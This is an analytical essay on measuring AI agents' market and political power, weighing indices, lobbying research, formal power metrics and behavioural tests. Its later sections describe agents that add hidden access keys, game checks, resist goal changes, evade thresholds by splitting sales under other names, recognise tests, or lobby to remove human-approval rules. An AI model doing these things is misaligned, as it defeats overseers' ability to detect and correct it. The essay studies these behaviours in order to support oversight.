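Market shares can also be a poor guide to dependence on AI models. In one of Kim and colleagues' simulated marketplaces, Qwen3 received 57.8% of users' questions. It scored 60 on a benchmark of factual questions, against 43 for the next-best model, Kimi K2.5. Every user had access to both, so if Qwen3 had disappeared, its users could have switched immediately, and the main loss would have been accuracy. An ordering agent used by 20 pharmacies could have far more power over them than Qwen3 had over its users if they could not easily replace it.

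The main objection to measures of dependence is that they estimate something that hasn't happened. The owner of a pharmacy may not know how long it would take to replace an agent, and may exaggerate it to get help or understate it to reassure investors. Experts get such estimates wrong too. According to Akimitsu, analysts long expected manufacturers to switch from copper to aluminium once copper cost three times as much. Copper has cost more than 3.5 times as much for most of the past five years, but manufacturers haven't switched. The 2022 OECD report describes the opposite mistake, in which Myspace's users left for Facebook despite switching costs that should have helped keep them.

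The hypothetical monopolist test has the same weakness, since it involves a price rise that nobody has made. But small price changes are common, so economists have much more evidence about them than about a complete loss of supply.

Actual interruptions are the best evidence. Akimitsu cites a 2016 study by Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat, who found that natural disasters affecting suppliers also caused large losses for their customers, especially when the suppliers' products were hard to replace. Researchers could study outages of AI services the same way, by comparing businesses that relied on the failed service with similar ones that didn't. They would need records of each business's sales, when it found a replacement, and whether it later returned to the original service.

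Businesses could also switch off an agent for a day, on randomly chosen dates, to see how well staff or another agent cope. They would learn little about a month-long interruption from a one-day test, because people can postpone some work for a day but not for a month. The test also wouldn't show what happens when many businesses lose the same agent at once. If 1,000 businesses use an agent and its competitors can take on only 100 new customers a week, one business switching alone could do so within days, but replacing the agent at all 1,000 would take ten weeks.

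## Can these measures register political influence?

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) began as a measure of political dependence. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, Hirschman (1945) asked how a state could use trade to gain power over other countries. Trade brings in goods useful in war, and it also lets a state threaten to stop trading. The threat is stronger the more the other country gains from the trade and the harder that trade would be to replace.

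In 1938 Nazi Germany bought about 59% of Bulgaria's exports, but these made up only about 1.5% of Germany's imports. A break in trade would have caused a crisis in Bulgaria without doing Germany much harm. Germany also often paid farmers in south-eastern Europe more than the world price, whereas an economist looking for buyer power would expect low prices. The high prices made other customers less attractive and gave exporters a reason to press their own governments to stay on good terms with Germany.

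To measure this dependence, Hirschman squared each partner's percentage share of a country's trade, added the squares and took the square root. If Bulgaria's other exports were spread thinly over many countries, its exports would score about 59 on this scale, or 3,500 without the square root. In the same calculation for Germany's imports, Bulgaria would add only about 2 points to the sum of squares.

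Orris Herfindahl reinvented the index in a 1950 dissertation on the US steel industry. He left out the square root and mentioned Hirschman in a footnote. According to Conversable Economist's *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020), Gideon Rosenbluth credited the index to Herfindahl in 1955 and later admitted the mistake. Other economists named it after Corrado Gini, whose measure of inequality is different. Hirschman set out the history in a short note in 1964.

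Hirschman applied his index to countries, and it described the dependent country. The threat to that country also depended on how little the other country would lose if trade stopped. The modern HHI is applied to industries and describes all the sellers in a market together, so it doesn't show how much any particular buyer depends on any particular seller.

Economists can still use the index the old way. Suppose a town gets 60% of its tax revenue from one data centre and the rest from thousands of households. The HHI of the town's revenue is about 3,600. If the centre's owner has 0.5% of the world's computing capacity, it adds only 0.25 points to the HHI for computing, but the town council would still hesitate to refuse it a permit. The 3,600 indicates that the owner could influence the council, though not that it has tried to.

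### Does market power buy political power?

The economist Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that market power and political power can reinforce each other. As Akimitsu summarises the argument, market power gives a firm the means and the motive to seek political power. Its high profits pay for lobbying, and it has more to lose from a new competitor or an unfavourable law. If politicians respond by keeping competitors out, profits stay high and can pay for more lobbying. Zingales called this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence.

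Rich firms in competitive industries also have money for lobbying, but one reason concentration may still matter is that it reduces free-riding. Suppose a tariff on imported candles would be worth $10 million in total to domestic candle makers, and a campaign for it would cost $1 million. If there are 100 equal firms, each would gain $100,000, so none would pay for the campaign alone. If there are five, each would gain $2 million, so any one of them would. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2021) explained the effect of mergers on lobbying this way in an early draft of *Political Power and Market Power*.

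The later version, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), relies mainly on a different mechanism. When several firms win a favourable rule, they compete away part of the benefit. A merged firm keeps more of the benefit, so it is willing to pay more for the rule.

In the model, two firms compete as in Cournot's theory, and each unit costs $1 to make. The price is:

P = A + R − Q

Here Q is total output, A reflects the size of the market, and R is the boost that regulation gives to demand for the firms' product, for example by taxing a substitute. The firms make payments to a regulator, which can stand for campaign contributions, useful information or bribes. The regulator then chooses R to maximise the industry's profit minus wR²/2, where w is the weight it puts on the harm from favouring the industry. The results are:

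- With two firms, R = 4(A − 1) / (9w − 4).
- After a merger, R = (A − 1) / (2w − 1).

In both cases the firms pay wR²/2, just enough to compensate the regulator for departing from the policy it would otherwise prefer. The table gives the results for A = 11 and w = 1, with output in millions of units.

| Industry | HHI | Price | Lerner index | Lobbying payments | Profit after lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
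| Two firms, no lobbying | 5,000 | $4.33 | 0.77 | $0 | $22 million |
| Two firms, lobbying | 5,000 | $7.00 | 0.86 | $32 million | $40 million |
| Merged firm, no lobbying | 10,000 | $6.00 | 0.83 | $0 | $25 million |
| Merged firm, lobbying | 10,000 | $11.00 | 0.91 | $50 million | $50 million |

The merger raises lobbying payments from $32 million to $50 million. But when the two separate firms start lobbying, the HHI doesn't change, even though their combined profit nearly doubles. The Lerner index rises from 0.77 to 0.86, but it would rise just as much if buyers came to like the product more. It can therefore reflect the gains from political influence without identifying their source.

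Free-riding reappears if lobbying has a set-up cost, such as opening an office in Washington. If only one of the two firms lobbies, it earns about $14.3 million after paying the regulator, while its rival earns $18.4 million without lobbying. Neither firm would open an office that cost more than about $3.2 million, but the merged firm would pay up to $25 million for one.

The model assumes that all the firms want the same rule. If a market leader lobbies for a rule and a challenger lobbies against it, a merger between them ends that conflict, and total lobbying can fall. Cowgill and colleagues acknowledge this, and so treat the effect of mergers as an empirical question.

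### Lobbying before and after mergers

Their data cover about 15,000 US companies from 1999 to 2017, in half-year periods. They treated companies that eventually merged as a single unit from the start, so they could compare the companies' total spending before and after the merger. They also controlled for revenue, because bigger companies lobby more.

After the average merger, a group spent $70,000 to $180,000 more on federal lobbying per half-year, or about 15% to 35% of what merging companies usually spent. Mergers also raised the chance that a group would set up its first in-house lobbying team by 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points, a large change given that only 8% of companies lobbied at the beginning of the period. Companies that set up a team lobbied in 87% of the remaining half-years. Campaign contributions rose by only $4,000 to $10,000 per half-year, and the increase was not statistically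 significant in every version of the analysis.

A company that expects a new law might merge and hire lobbyists for the same reason. Cowgill and colleagues therefore used a second method based on merger waves, which are periods when mergers become more common across the economy. Some companies are more exposed to these waves than others. The results again suggested that mergers lead to more lobbying. They also found little sign that lobbying spending rose before mergers, as it would have if companies were mainly lobbying for approval of the deal. Mergers plausibly cause more lobbying, but both methods would fail if the companies most exposed to merger waves also had new reasons to lobby at those times.

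The increase was larger when the merging companies were large and when they belonged to the same industry. This fits the theory, since a merger between a candle maker and an airline would not reduce competition between them. Spending by whole industries and their trade associations rose too.

A 2023 study by Nolan McCarty and Sepehr Shahshahani found no strong relationship between the concentration of an industry and the concentration of its lobbying expenditure. This finding is compatible with the previous result. If every firm in an industry doubled its lobbying after two of them merged, total spending would double while each firm's share stayed the same.

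Political donations can also shift with a company's ownership when no market share changes. Cowgill and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Marianne Bertrand and co-authors of corporate political action committees (PACs), the funds through which US companies organise campaign contributions. After an investor bought a large stake in a company, that company's PAC became twice as likely to donate to a politician whom the investor's PAC supported.

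The merger study supports the first half of Zingales's loop, in which market power leads to political spending. It does not test whether the spending led to laws that protected the companies. Its relevance to AI agents is also limited, because they can gain market share without merging.

### Two per cent of the seats and a third of the power

Even a perfect record of who holds what share of a political resource can be misleading. Suppose three parties have 49%, 49% and 2% of the seats in a parliament. The HHI is 49² + 49² + 2² = 4,806, of which the smallest party contributes 4 points. But no party has a majority alone and any two have one together, so the party with 2% is worth as much to a coalition as either of the others.

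The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf used in 1965 to criticise weighted voting, measures a party's voting power by counting the winning coalitions in which it is critical, meaning that the coalition would lose without it. If any two of three parties have a majority, both members of each pair are critical. No party is critical in a coalition of all three, because the other two would still have a majority. Each party is critical twice, so each has a third of the voting power.

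If the first party then wins 2% of all seats from the second, the split becomes 51%, 47% and 2%. The HHI rises only from 4,806 to 4,814, but the first party's share of the voting power rises from a third to 100%, because it no longer needs another party's votes.

Banzhaf's example was the board of Nassau County, New York, whose members cast 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes. A motion needed 58 of the 115 votes, so it passed if at least two of the three members with the most votes supported it, and failed otherwise. The member with 21 votes had 18% of the total but could never change a result.

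The Banzhaf index treats every coalition as equally likely, which is seldom true. If the two parties with 49% each refused to work together, the party with 2% would decide every vote on which those two disagreed. The index also covers only those who vote in parliament. A company or an AI agent has no seat there, so its influence depends on whom it can persuade, and persuading the smallest party might be enough.

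### AI companies and the 2026 midterms

OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on US federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Meta reported $24.4 million in 2024, about 14 times as much as OpenAI, although OpenAI had the more widely used chatbot. Meta's total includes lobbying on social media, privacy and other matters, and the disclosures don't divide spending by issue.

Spending on the November 2026 midterm elections was much larger. Leading the Future, a network of committees that can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and reported raising $125 million by the end of that year. It favoured light regulation of AI, and its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports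 candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Because AI companies and their investors were funding opposing campaigns, adding the sums together would overstate the industry's overall influence.

A group's record of election wins is a poor measure of how much influence its money had. A group that supports 20 candidates who each already have a 95% chance of winning can expect 19 victories even if its money changes nothing. Another group might spend its money on ten difficult races and raise each candidate's chance from 30% to 40%. It can expect six defeats, but its spending has gained its side one seat on average. Money can also have an effect outside elections, if a legislator drops a bill to avoid becoming a target.

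### Spending, access and changed rules

Spending is the easiest of the candidate measures to collect, but it records how much a buyer paid for influence, not how much they got. Access to officials comes closer to measuring the influence obtained. In a field experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the request described the people attending as donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to take part. The wording was assigned at random, so the difference was not due to donors having different things to say.

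Access also has a market price. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in 2012 that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost an average of 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Clients had apparently been paying for the connection, since the lobbyists' expertise had not changed. But access doesn't guarantee influence, because an official can meet with a lobbyist and ignore everything they say.

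Changes in votes and rules matter most but are the hardest to attribute to anyone. In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three quarters of the cases, contributions had no significant effect or seemed to have the opposite of the expected effect. Even a positive correlation would be ambiguous because donors give to politicians who already agree with them.

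Lobbying can be worth paying for even if it only slightly raises a bill's chance of passing. Suppose a bill would bring a company $500 million, and $2 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing from 10% to 11%. The extra percentage point is worth $5 million on average, so the company more than doubles its money. But to detect such an effect reliably, researchers would need to compare about 15,000 bills that had this lobbying with 15,000 similar ones that didn't. Karam Kang used an economic model in a 2016 study of energy legislation and found that lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy passed, but an average return of more than 130%.

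These difficulties help explain why competition authorities don't try to include political influence in their figures. The authorities also have little legal reason to, since US antitrust law generally leaves companies free to lobby together for laws that restrict competition.

### When would the influence belong to an AI agent?

The lobbying and election spending described above is influence by companies and their investors. If a company used an AI agent to write its letters to legislators, the influence would still be the company's if the agent was pursuing the aim the company gave it.

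Before attributing influence to the agent, investigators would need evidence that it had chosen a political aim nobody gave it. Suppose a retailer tells its purchasing agent to get a delivery permit from the town council. The agent gets the permit but also persuades the council to drop a rule requiring human approval of large automated purchases. The retailer's instructions and the agent's messages would show whether the second request was the agent's own idea. Giving the same task to a different model would help show whether the request came from this agent's tendencies or was an obvious way to carry out the instructions.

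Investigators would then have to show that the council would have kept the rule if the agent had not written to it. One case could hardly prove this. But if the retailer operated in 100 towns and the agent had written to 50 of them chosen at random, investigators could compare how many towns in each group dropped the rule.

Spending would be a particularly bad measure of an agent's influence because agents can produce political messages so cheaply. Automation had begun to weaken the link between spending and the amount of political activity even before language models were common. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them for $4.2 million, or about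 49 cents each. A college student who opposed the repeal had submitted another 7.7 million with simple software, at almost no cost. The commission repealed the rules anyway, so the number of messages didn't measure influence any better than spending did.

US lobbying disclosures would probably miss an AI agent. They list the companies and people who lobby, and a person generally counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least 20% of their working time for a client. An agent that spent the quarter ordering stock for a company could also write to every member of Congress in a few minutes and stay far below that threshold.

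## Would a composite index or a direct measure of power do better?

An AI agent's sales, the losses it could cause by stopping work, and its influence over a town council are measured in different units. A composite index converts such quantities into scores and combines them into a single number. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes such an index for AI.

### Whose power would the index cover?

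The proposed AI Power Disparity Index covers four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. It would describe the power of each group over each of the others. The approach comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Each relationship has six dimensions:

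- A's bases, which are resources such as money or data.
- A's means, or how A uses those resources, for example by funding research or passing a law.
- The scope, meaning which of B's actions A can affect.
- The degree, or how much A changes the probability of each action.
- The cost to A of influencing B.
- The cost to B of complying.

Suppose a university has a 20% chance of starting a course on AI, and a company's offer of free computing time raises that chance to 70%. The degree of the company's power over the decision is then 50 percentage points.

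Four groups make 12 relationships, because A's power over B can differ from B's power over A. With six dimensions for each relationship, the index has 72 entries. Splitting the technology sector into ten companies would give 13 actors, 156 relationships and 936 entries.

Kim and colleagues want an index partly because single numbers such as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) have been influential. But they also say that treating power as one-dimensional and reducing it to resources such as money are common mistakes in measuring it. They therefore plan to publish a power profile of each actor, a set of scores for each relationship and a written report. They leave open whether to add up the profiles.

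The 2025 paper contains no scores. It covers defining the concept, the first of ten steps in a handbook on composite indices by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Later steps include choosing data, scaling the indicators and weighting them. The researchers recommend making these choices with the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again until their views stop changing.

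Anonymity should keep prominent experts from swaying the others, but the panel could still settle on a wrong answer. The panel would also include people from technology companies, who would have a reason to favour indicators that make their employers look less powerful.

The index's main limitation for measuring the power of AI agents is that it covers only groups of people. It defines influence as a relation "among human actors" and by design excludes the power of algorithms themselves. If an AI agent persuaded a council to drop a rule, the index might not record the influence at all, and if it did, it would attribute it to the agent's owner or developer.

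Agents could be a fifth group. For Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market, the base would be its budget, the means would include recommending that Andon Labs dismiss a worker, and the scope would include whether that worker keeps their job. The degree would be harder to estimate, because nobody knows how likely Andon Labs was to dismiss the worker without Luna's recommendation.

### A dashboard for competition

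A dashboard shows several indices side by side. Reiko Aoki, of the Japan Fair Trade Commission and Hitotsubashi University, proposes a dashboard of six indices in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (2026): market power, entry and scaling, innovation, market mobility, switching, and access to strategic inputs. Aoki designed it to measure competition between companies in digital markets, with AI as the main example.

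Some of these indices could give earlier warning than a markup. If an agent signed exclusive contracts with every wax supplier in a region, rival candle makers would lose access to a strategic input months before the price of candles rose. An index of switching could detect pharmacies that have no quick alternative to their ordering agent.

But a sign of healthy competition can also be a sign of an agent's growing power. An agent that improved its product quickly would raise the innovation index while gaining customers and money. One that entered 400 markets would raise the entry index in all of them. To measure an agent's power, the dashboard would have to record who was innovating and entering, as well as how much.

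### How weights decide the ranking

Aoki would weight the six indices differently for different technologies and change the weights over time. This is reasonable, since access to chips matters more for developing AI models than for selling candles. But which agent looks more powerful can depend on the weights.

Suppose agent A scores 0.8 for wealth and 0.2 for influence over people, while agent B scores 0.3 and 0.6.

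| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Weights of 0.3 for wealth and 0.7 for influence | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Equal weights, after rescaling each score so that the leader gets 1 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Geometric mean (the square root of the two scores multiplied together) | 0.40 | 0.42 |

With equal weights, A scores higher than B. B overtakes A once the weight on wealth falls below 44%, and no fact about either agent determines whether the right weight is 40% or 50%. If an analyst used equal weights one year and put 30% on wealth and 70% on influence the next, A's score would drop from 0.50 to 0.38 even if its wealth and influence stayed the same.

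Rescaling the scores or replacing the ordinary average with a geometric mean can also put B ahead of A, even if the weights stay the same. The UN's Human Development Index has used a geometric mean since 2010. With a geometric mean, a low score in one dimension pulls down the total more, which makes sense for human development because a high income is a poor substitute for good health. This is less suitable for measuring power, because an agent with a wealth score of 1 and an influence score of 0 would get a total of 0, even though it could use its money to buy influence.

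Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. An agent that scored 0.9 for wealth and 0.7 for influence would rank above both A and B with any of these methods. If both of A's scores rose over a year, A would have become more powerful by any sensible weighting. A dashboard is therefore more reliable for following one agent over time than for ranking different agents, if the analyst publishes the separate scores and recalculates old totals whenever the weights change.

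### Counting what an agent could do

Another approach starts from a definition of power instead of a list of indicators. In 2021 Turner and co-authors defined an agent's power as the average value it could attain over a distribution of possible goals. In the simplest case, the agent chooses one outcome from those it can reach:

power = average, over all the goals, of the value of the best reachable outcome

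The full definition leaves out the value of the agent's current position, which the agent can no longer change, and adjusts for the discounting of later rewards.

Suppose a goal assigns each outcome a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that its owner has switched off can reach only one outcome, which is worth 1/2 on average. If the agent can choose between two outcomes, the better one is worth 2/3 on average. With three outcomes, the best is worth 3/4 on average, and with k outcomes, k / (k + 1).

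This measure counts options the agent hasn't used. An agent that obeyed the law and saved its profits would score higher as its savings gave it more options, so overseers could in principle see its power grow long before it did any harm. They wouldn't need to know its motives or define the boundaries of a market.

They would have to draw boundaries between outcomes instead, though. Suppose an agent can keep its shop as it is, close it, or open a second one. That makes three outcomes and a score of 0.75. If each of 50 possible sites for the second shop counts as a separate outcome, there are 52 outcomes and the score is 0.98, although the agent's abilities are the same.

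### Measuring human power in bits

Overseers could also measure the power people have left. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure of human power that an AI system could be built to increase. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a similar measure from explicit axioms. If C(g) is the probability that a person would attain goal g if they pursued it, the person's power in bits is:

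W = log₂ Σ C(g)²

Someone who can attain any one of four goals with certainty has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If each attempt had only a 50% chance of success, the sum would be 4 × 0.5² = 1, and the person would have log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The exponent can be any number above 1, and the researchers suggest 2. Any exponent above 1 makes two certain goals count for more than four with a 50% chance each. The 2026 version also gives less weight to goals that take longer to attain.

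The formula also allows for human error, so extra options can reduce a person's power. In one of the paper's models, people are more likely to choose the wrong option when the list is long. With a moderate error rate, a person has the most power with about six options, and hardly more with 20 options than with two.

To combine the power of several people, the 2026 paper uses:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξW)

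Here ξ sets how much weight the measure gives to the least powerful. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit of power each, so P is 0. If one of them falls to 0 bits, P becomes negative no matter how much power the other gains. The HHI, by contrast, gives the most weight to the largest sellers.

This suits the worry that AI agents will leave people with less control. If a town's pharmacists could attain fewer of their goals after they started using an ordering agent, P would fall even if every pharmacy's sales rose. But an agent could also gain power without anyone losing any. Heitzig and Potham give the example of an AI system that does research and shares its findings with people, who can't understand all of them. The people gain some power, but the system gains more, and a measure of human power would show only the people's gain.

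So far, these measures work only in very simple settings. In the 2025 paper, a simulated robot learned to increase the power of a person stuck behind a locked door in a small grid. It fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way in all five training runs, without knowing where the person wanted to go. A program can work out which squares the person can reach in that grid. To measure a real pharmacist's power, someone would have to list the pharmacist's possible goals and estimate the chance of attaining each.

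### Positions that no score can rank

Even a perfect list of an agent's options may not be enough to determine how powerful it is. Tarsney (2025) proved in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that we can't rank some positions by power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

Suppose a town council will pick one of four plans at random unless an AI agent intervenes. An agent with a veto can rule out any one plan, which leaves each of the others with a probability of 1/3. An agent with a good lobbyist can raise the probability of any one plan to 1/2, which leaves each of the others with 1/6. The table shows the value each agent can expect. It is an example of the construction in Tarsney's proof.

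| What the agent wants | With the veto | With the lobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad plan (worth 0, the others 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| To get one good plan (worth 1, the others 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Random values between 0 and 1 for each plan | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An agent that is easy to please would choose the veto, and one that is hard to please would choose the lobbyist's position. An average like the one Turner and co-authors use can rank the two positions, but the ranking depends on the distribution of goals. With the random values in the last row, the two positions tie exactly.

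The measure of human power has the same problem. If each goal on the list is for a particular plan to win, a person with the lobbyist has 0 bits of power and a person with the veto has about −1.2. If each goal is for a particular plan to lose, the person with the lobbyist has about 1.5 bits and the person with the veto has 2.

Tarsney assumes that an agent's goals are random, with no outcome favoured in advance and no set of goals ruled out. Tarsney then proves that no ranking of every pair of positions can guarantee that such an agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one. Any single score for power must therefore either leave some pairs unranked or rely on assumptions about goals. The weights in a composite index are such assumptions, because a high weight on wealth suits goals that money can achieve.

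Scores can still be useful despite this result. Overseers may care less about what a random agent would choose than about a few dangerous outcomes, such as the agent preventing its own shutdown or moving money out of its owner's reach. They could estimate the agent's chance of causing each one and ignore minor abilities, such as choosing between candle suppliers. Their score would still depend on assumptions about goals, but they would have a clear reason for those assumptions.

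Some positions can also be ranked without any assumptions about goals. If one position offers every option that another does and at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. Luna would have more power in this sense if it could sign leases in addition to everything it can do now. But if it gained that right and lost the right to hire, the ranking would depend on its goals.

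An owner could apply this idea by keeping a dated list of an agent's permissions, such as its spending limit and the accounts it can use. If the owner added permissions without removing any, the list would show that the agent's power was growing. The owner already needs most of this information to run the agent. The list would miss abilities that nobody granted, such as being good at persuading suppliers.

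Tarsney adds that power is easier to rank when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goals would want such power. But measures that agree only at that point would give no early warning. As long as agents run shops among many competitors, most comparisons will involve trade-offs like the one between the veto and the lobbyist.

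### Testing for a tendency to seek power

Behavioural tests measure what an agent tends to do when it has a chance to gain power. In *SysAdmin*, a benchmark by Azarm and colleagues, each model managed a Linux computer through a series of ten tasks, with up to 25 turns per task. It could see the names of upcoming tasks and the results of automatic checks on its work. Models exceeded what their tasks required at corrected rates of 0 to about 5%.

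Each task could be completed legitimately, but also gave the model a way to gain something extra. For example, a model asked to secure remote logins might also add its own key so it could get back in later. A model asked to create an account for an auditor might also give itself unrestricted access.

Separate AI judges looked for five behaviours: self-preservation, increasing autonomy, acquiring resources, modifying the environment and concealment. The researchers also varied the pressure on the models, for instance by warning them that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of the checks.

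The judges tended to flag too much, so the researchers corrected the rates using cases that people had labelled. This correction matters a lot when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 4% of harmless tasks. If it flags 6% of all tasks, the true rate is 2.3%, and about two thirds of the flags are false alarms.

The judges detected power-seeking every time models were explicitly told to seek power, so the test can catch obvious cases, but subtle ones may be harder to spot. If the tasks were divided evenly, each model did 400. Even a model that showed no power-seeking in 400 independent tasks could have a true rate of about 0.7%. At that rate, a model doing 1,000 similar tasks a day would seek power about seven times a day.

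The researchers found other problems more often than power-seeking. Some models gamed the checks, and some resisted changes to their goals.

These rates measure an agent's tendency to seek power, not the power it holds, so overseers also need to know what opportunities it has. A model with a rate of 5% can gain little on a computer with no network connection, while one that makes a payment a day for each of 10,000 shops would seek power about ten times a day at a rate of only 0.1%, and it would have access to real money.

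The advantage of a behavioural test is that developers can run it before an agent has any customers, when its market share and savings are both zero. But a model that recognised the test could behave well until someone deployed it. Azarm and colleagues made the test resemble real work and read the models' written reasoning for signs that they had recognised it. This check would have missed a model that recognised the test without writing that down.

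### Staying just below the threshold

If crossing a threshold has consequences, those being measured have a reason to stay just below it. Schrepel and Auer note that a market share above a threshold can make a firm legally dominant. Suppose a law required human approval of all large purchases by any agent with more than 30% of a market. An agent with 32% could turn customers away until it reached 29%. It could also keep all its customers and record some of the sales under another company's name.

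An agent can stay below a market-share threshold by turning customers away, in which case the threshold has worked, at least in that market. But it can also move sales to another name, which lowers its measured share without reducing its power. The HHI is just as easy to distort. An agent with a 40% share adds 1,600 points to the index, but only 400 if it splits its sales equally among four companies that appear unrelated.

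People respond to thresholds too. Many French labour rules apply to firms with at least 50 employees, and a 2016 study by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found unusually many firms just below that size. In 2001 the United States raised the size above which companies had to report a merger in advance. Thomas Wollmann found in 2019 that mergers between competitors then became more common among the newly exempt deals.

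A composite index is harder to game because it covers more than one kind of power, but if the weights are public, an agent can lower its score by shifting toward the kind with the lower weight. Suppose the weights are 0.3 for wealth and 0.7 for influence, and the threshold is 0.45. Agent B scores 0.3 for wealth and 0.6 for influence, so its total of 0.51 is above the threshold. If it stopped paying for influence and saved the money, its scores might change to 0.5 and 0.4, which would lower its total to 0.43, and it could buy the influence back later.

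Formal measures can have this problem too. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power, and warn that an AI system that fully maximised it might push those aspects to bad extremes. They therefore design the system to favour high-scoring actions without always choosing the highest. An agent trained to keep its own score low could likewise gain power in ways the measure misses.

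Overseers can look for gaming in data on many agents. If the threshold were a 30% market share, and 80 agents had shares between 28% and 30% while only five had shares between 30% and 32%, many of the 80 would probably be avoiding the threshold. This doesn't work for a single agent, because a share of 29% could easily be genuine. Overseers could also keep the threshold secret or change it often, but businesses would then have trouble knowing which rules applied to them.

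### Comparing the measures

The table compares these measures by what data they need, how early they could show that an agent's power is growing, and how hard they are to game.

| Measure | Data needed | Warning time | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | Sales of every seller in a defined market | Moderate if the agent grows in one market, poor if it spreads over many | Low: the agent can split its sales |
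| HHI | The same | Poor: the index can fall as the agent grows | Low: the agent can split its sales |
| Lerner index and markup | Prices and marginal costs, or estimates of them | Poor: margins can stay low while the agent expands | Low if the agent keeps the accounts |
| Composite index | Many indicators, plus weights | Moderate: a fast-moving indicator can get lost in the total | Moderate: the agent can shift to power with a low weight |
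| Dashboard | Many indicators | Better: each indicator is visible separately | Moderate: the agent has to keep several indicators low |
| Formal measure | Everything the agent could do, and a set of goals | Potentially the longest, since it counts unused options | Unknown: the agent could hide what it can do |
| Behavioural test | Access to the agent and realistic tasks | Long: it works before deployment | Low if the agent recognises the test |

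A composite index that included market shares and markups would still have the gaps in market data that Thomas describes and the problems with margins that Hovenkamp describes. People would also disagree about how to weight its components.

Formal measures and behavioural tests could give the earliest warnings, but nobody can yet calculate the formal measures for a real business, and a capable agent might pass a test by hiding its intentions. A list of the agent's permissions is a crude substitute for a formal measure, but it could partly make up for the weakness of tests, because the agent couldn't remove a bank account from a list that its owner and the bank kept. If the list grew quickly, the owner would have a reason to test the agent again or withdraw some permissions, even if it had passed every test so far.
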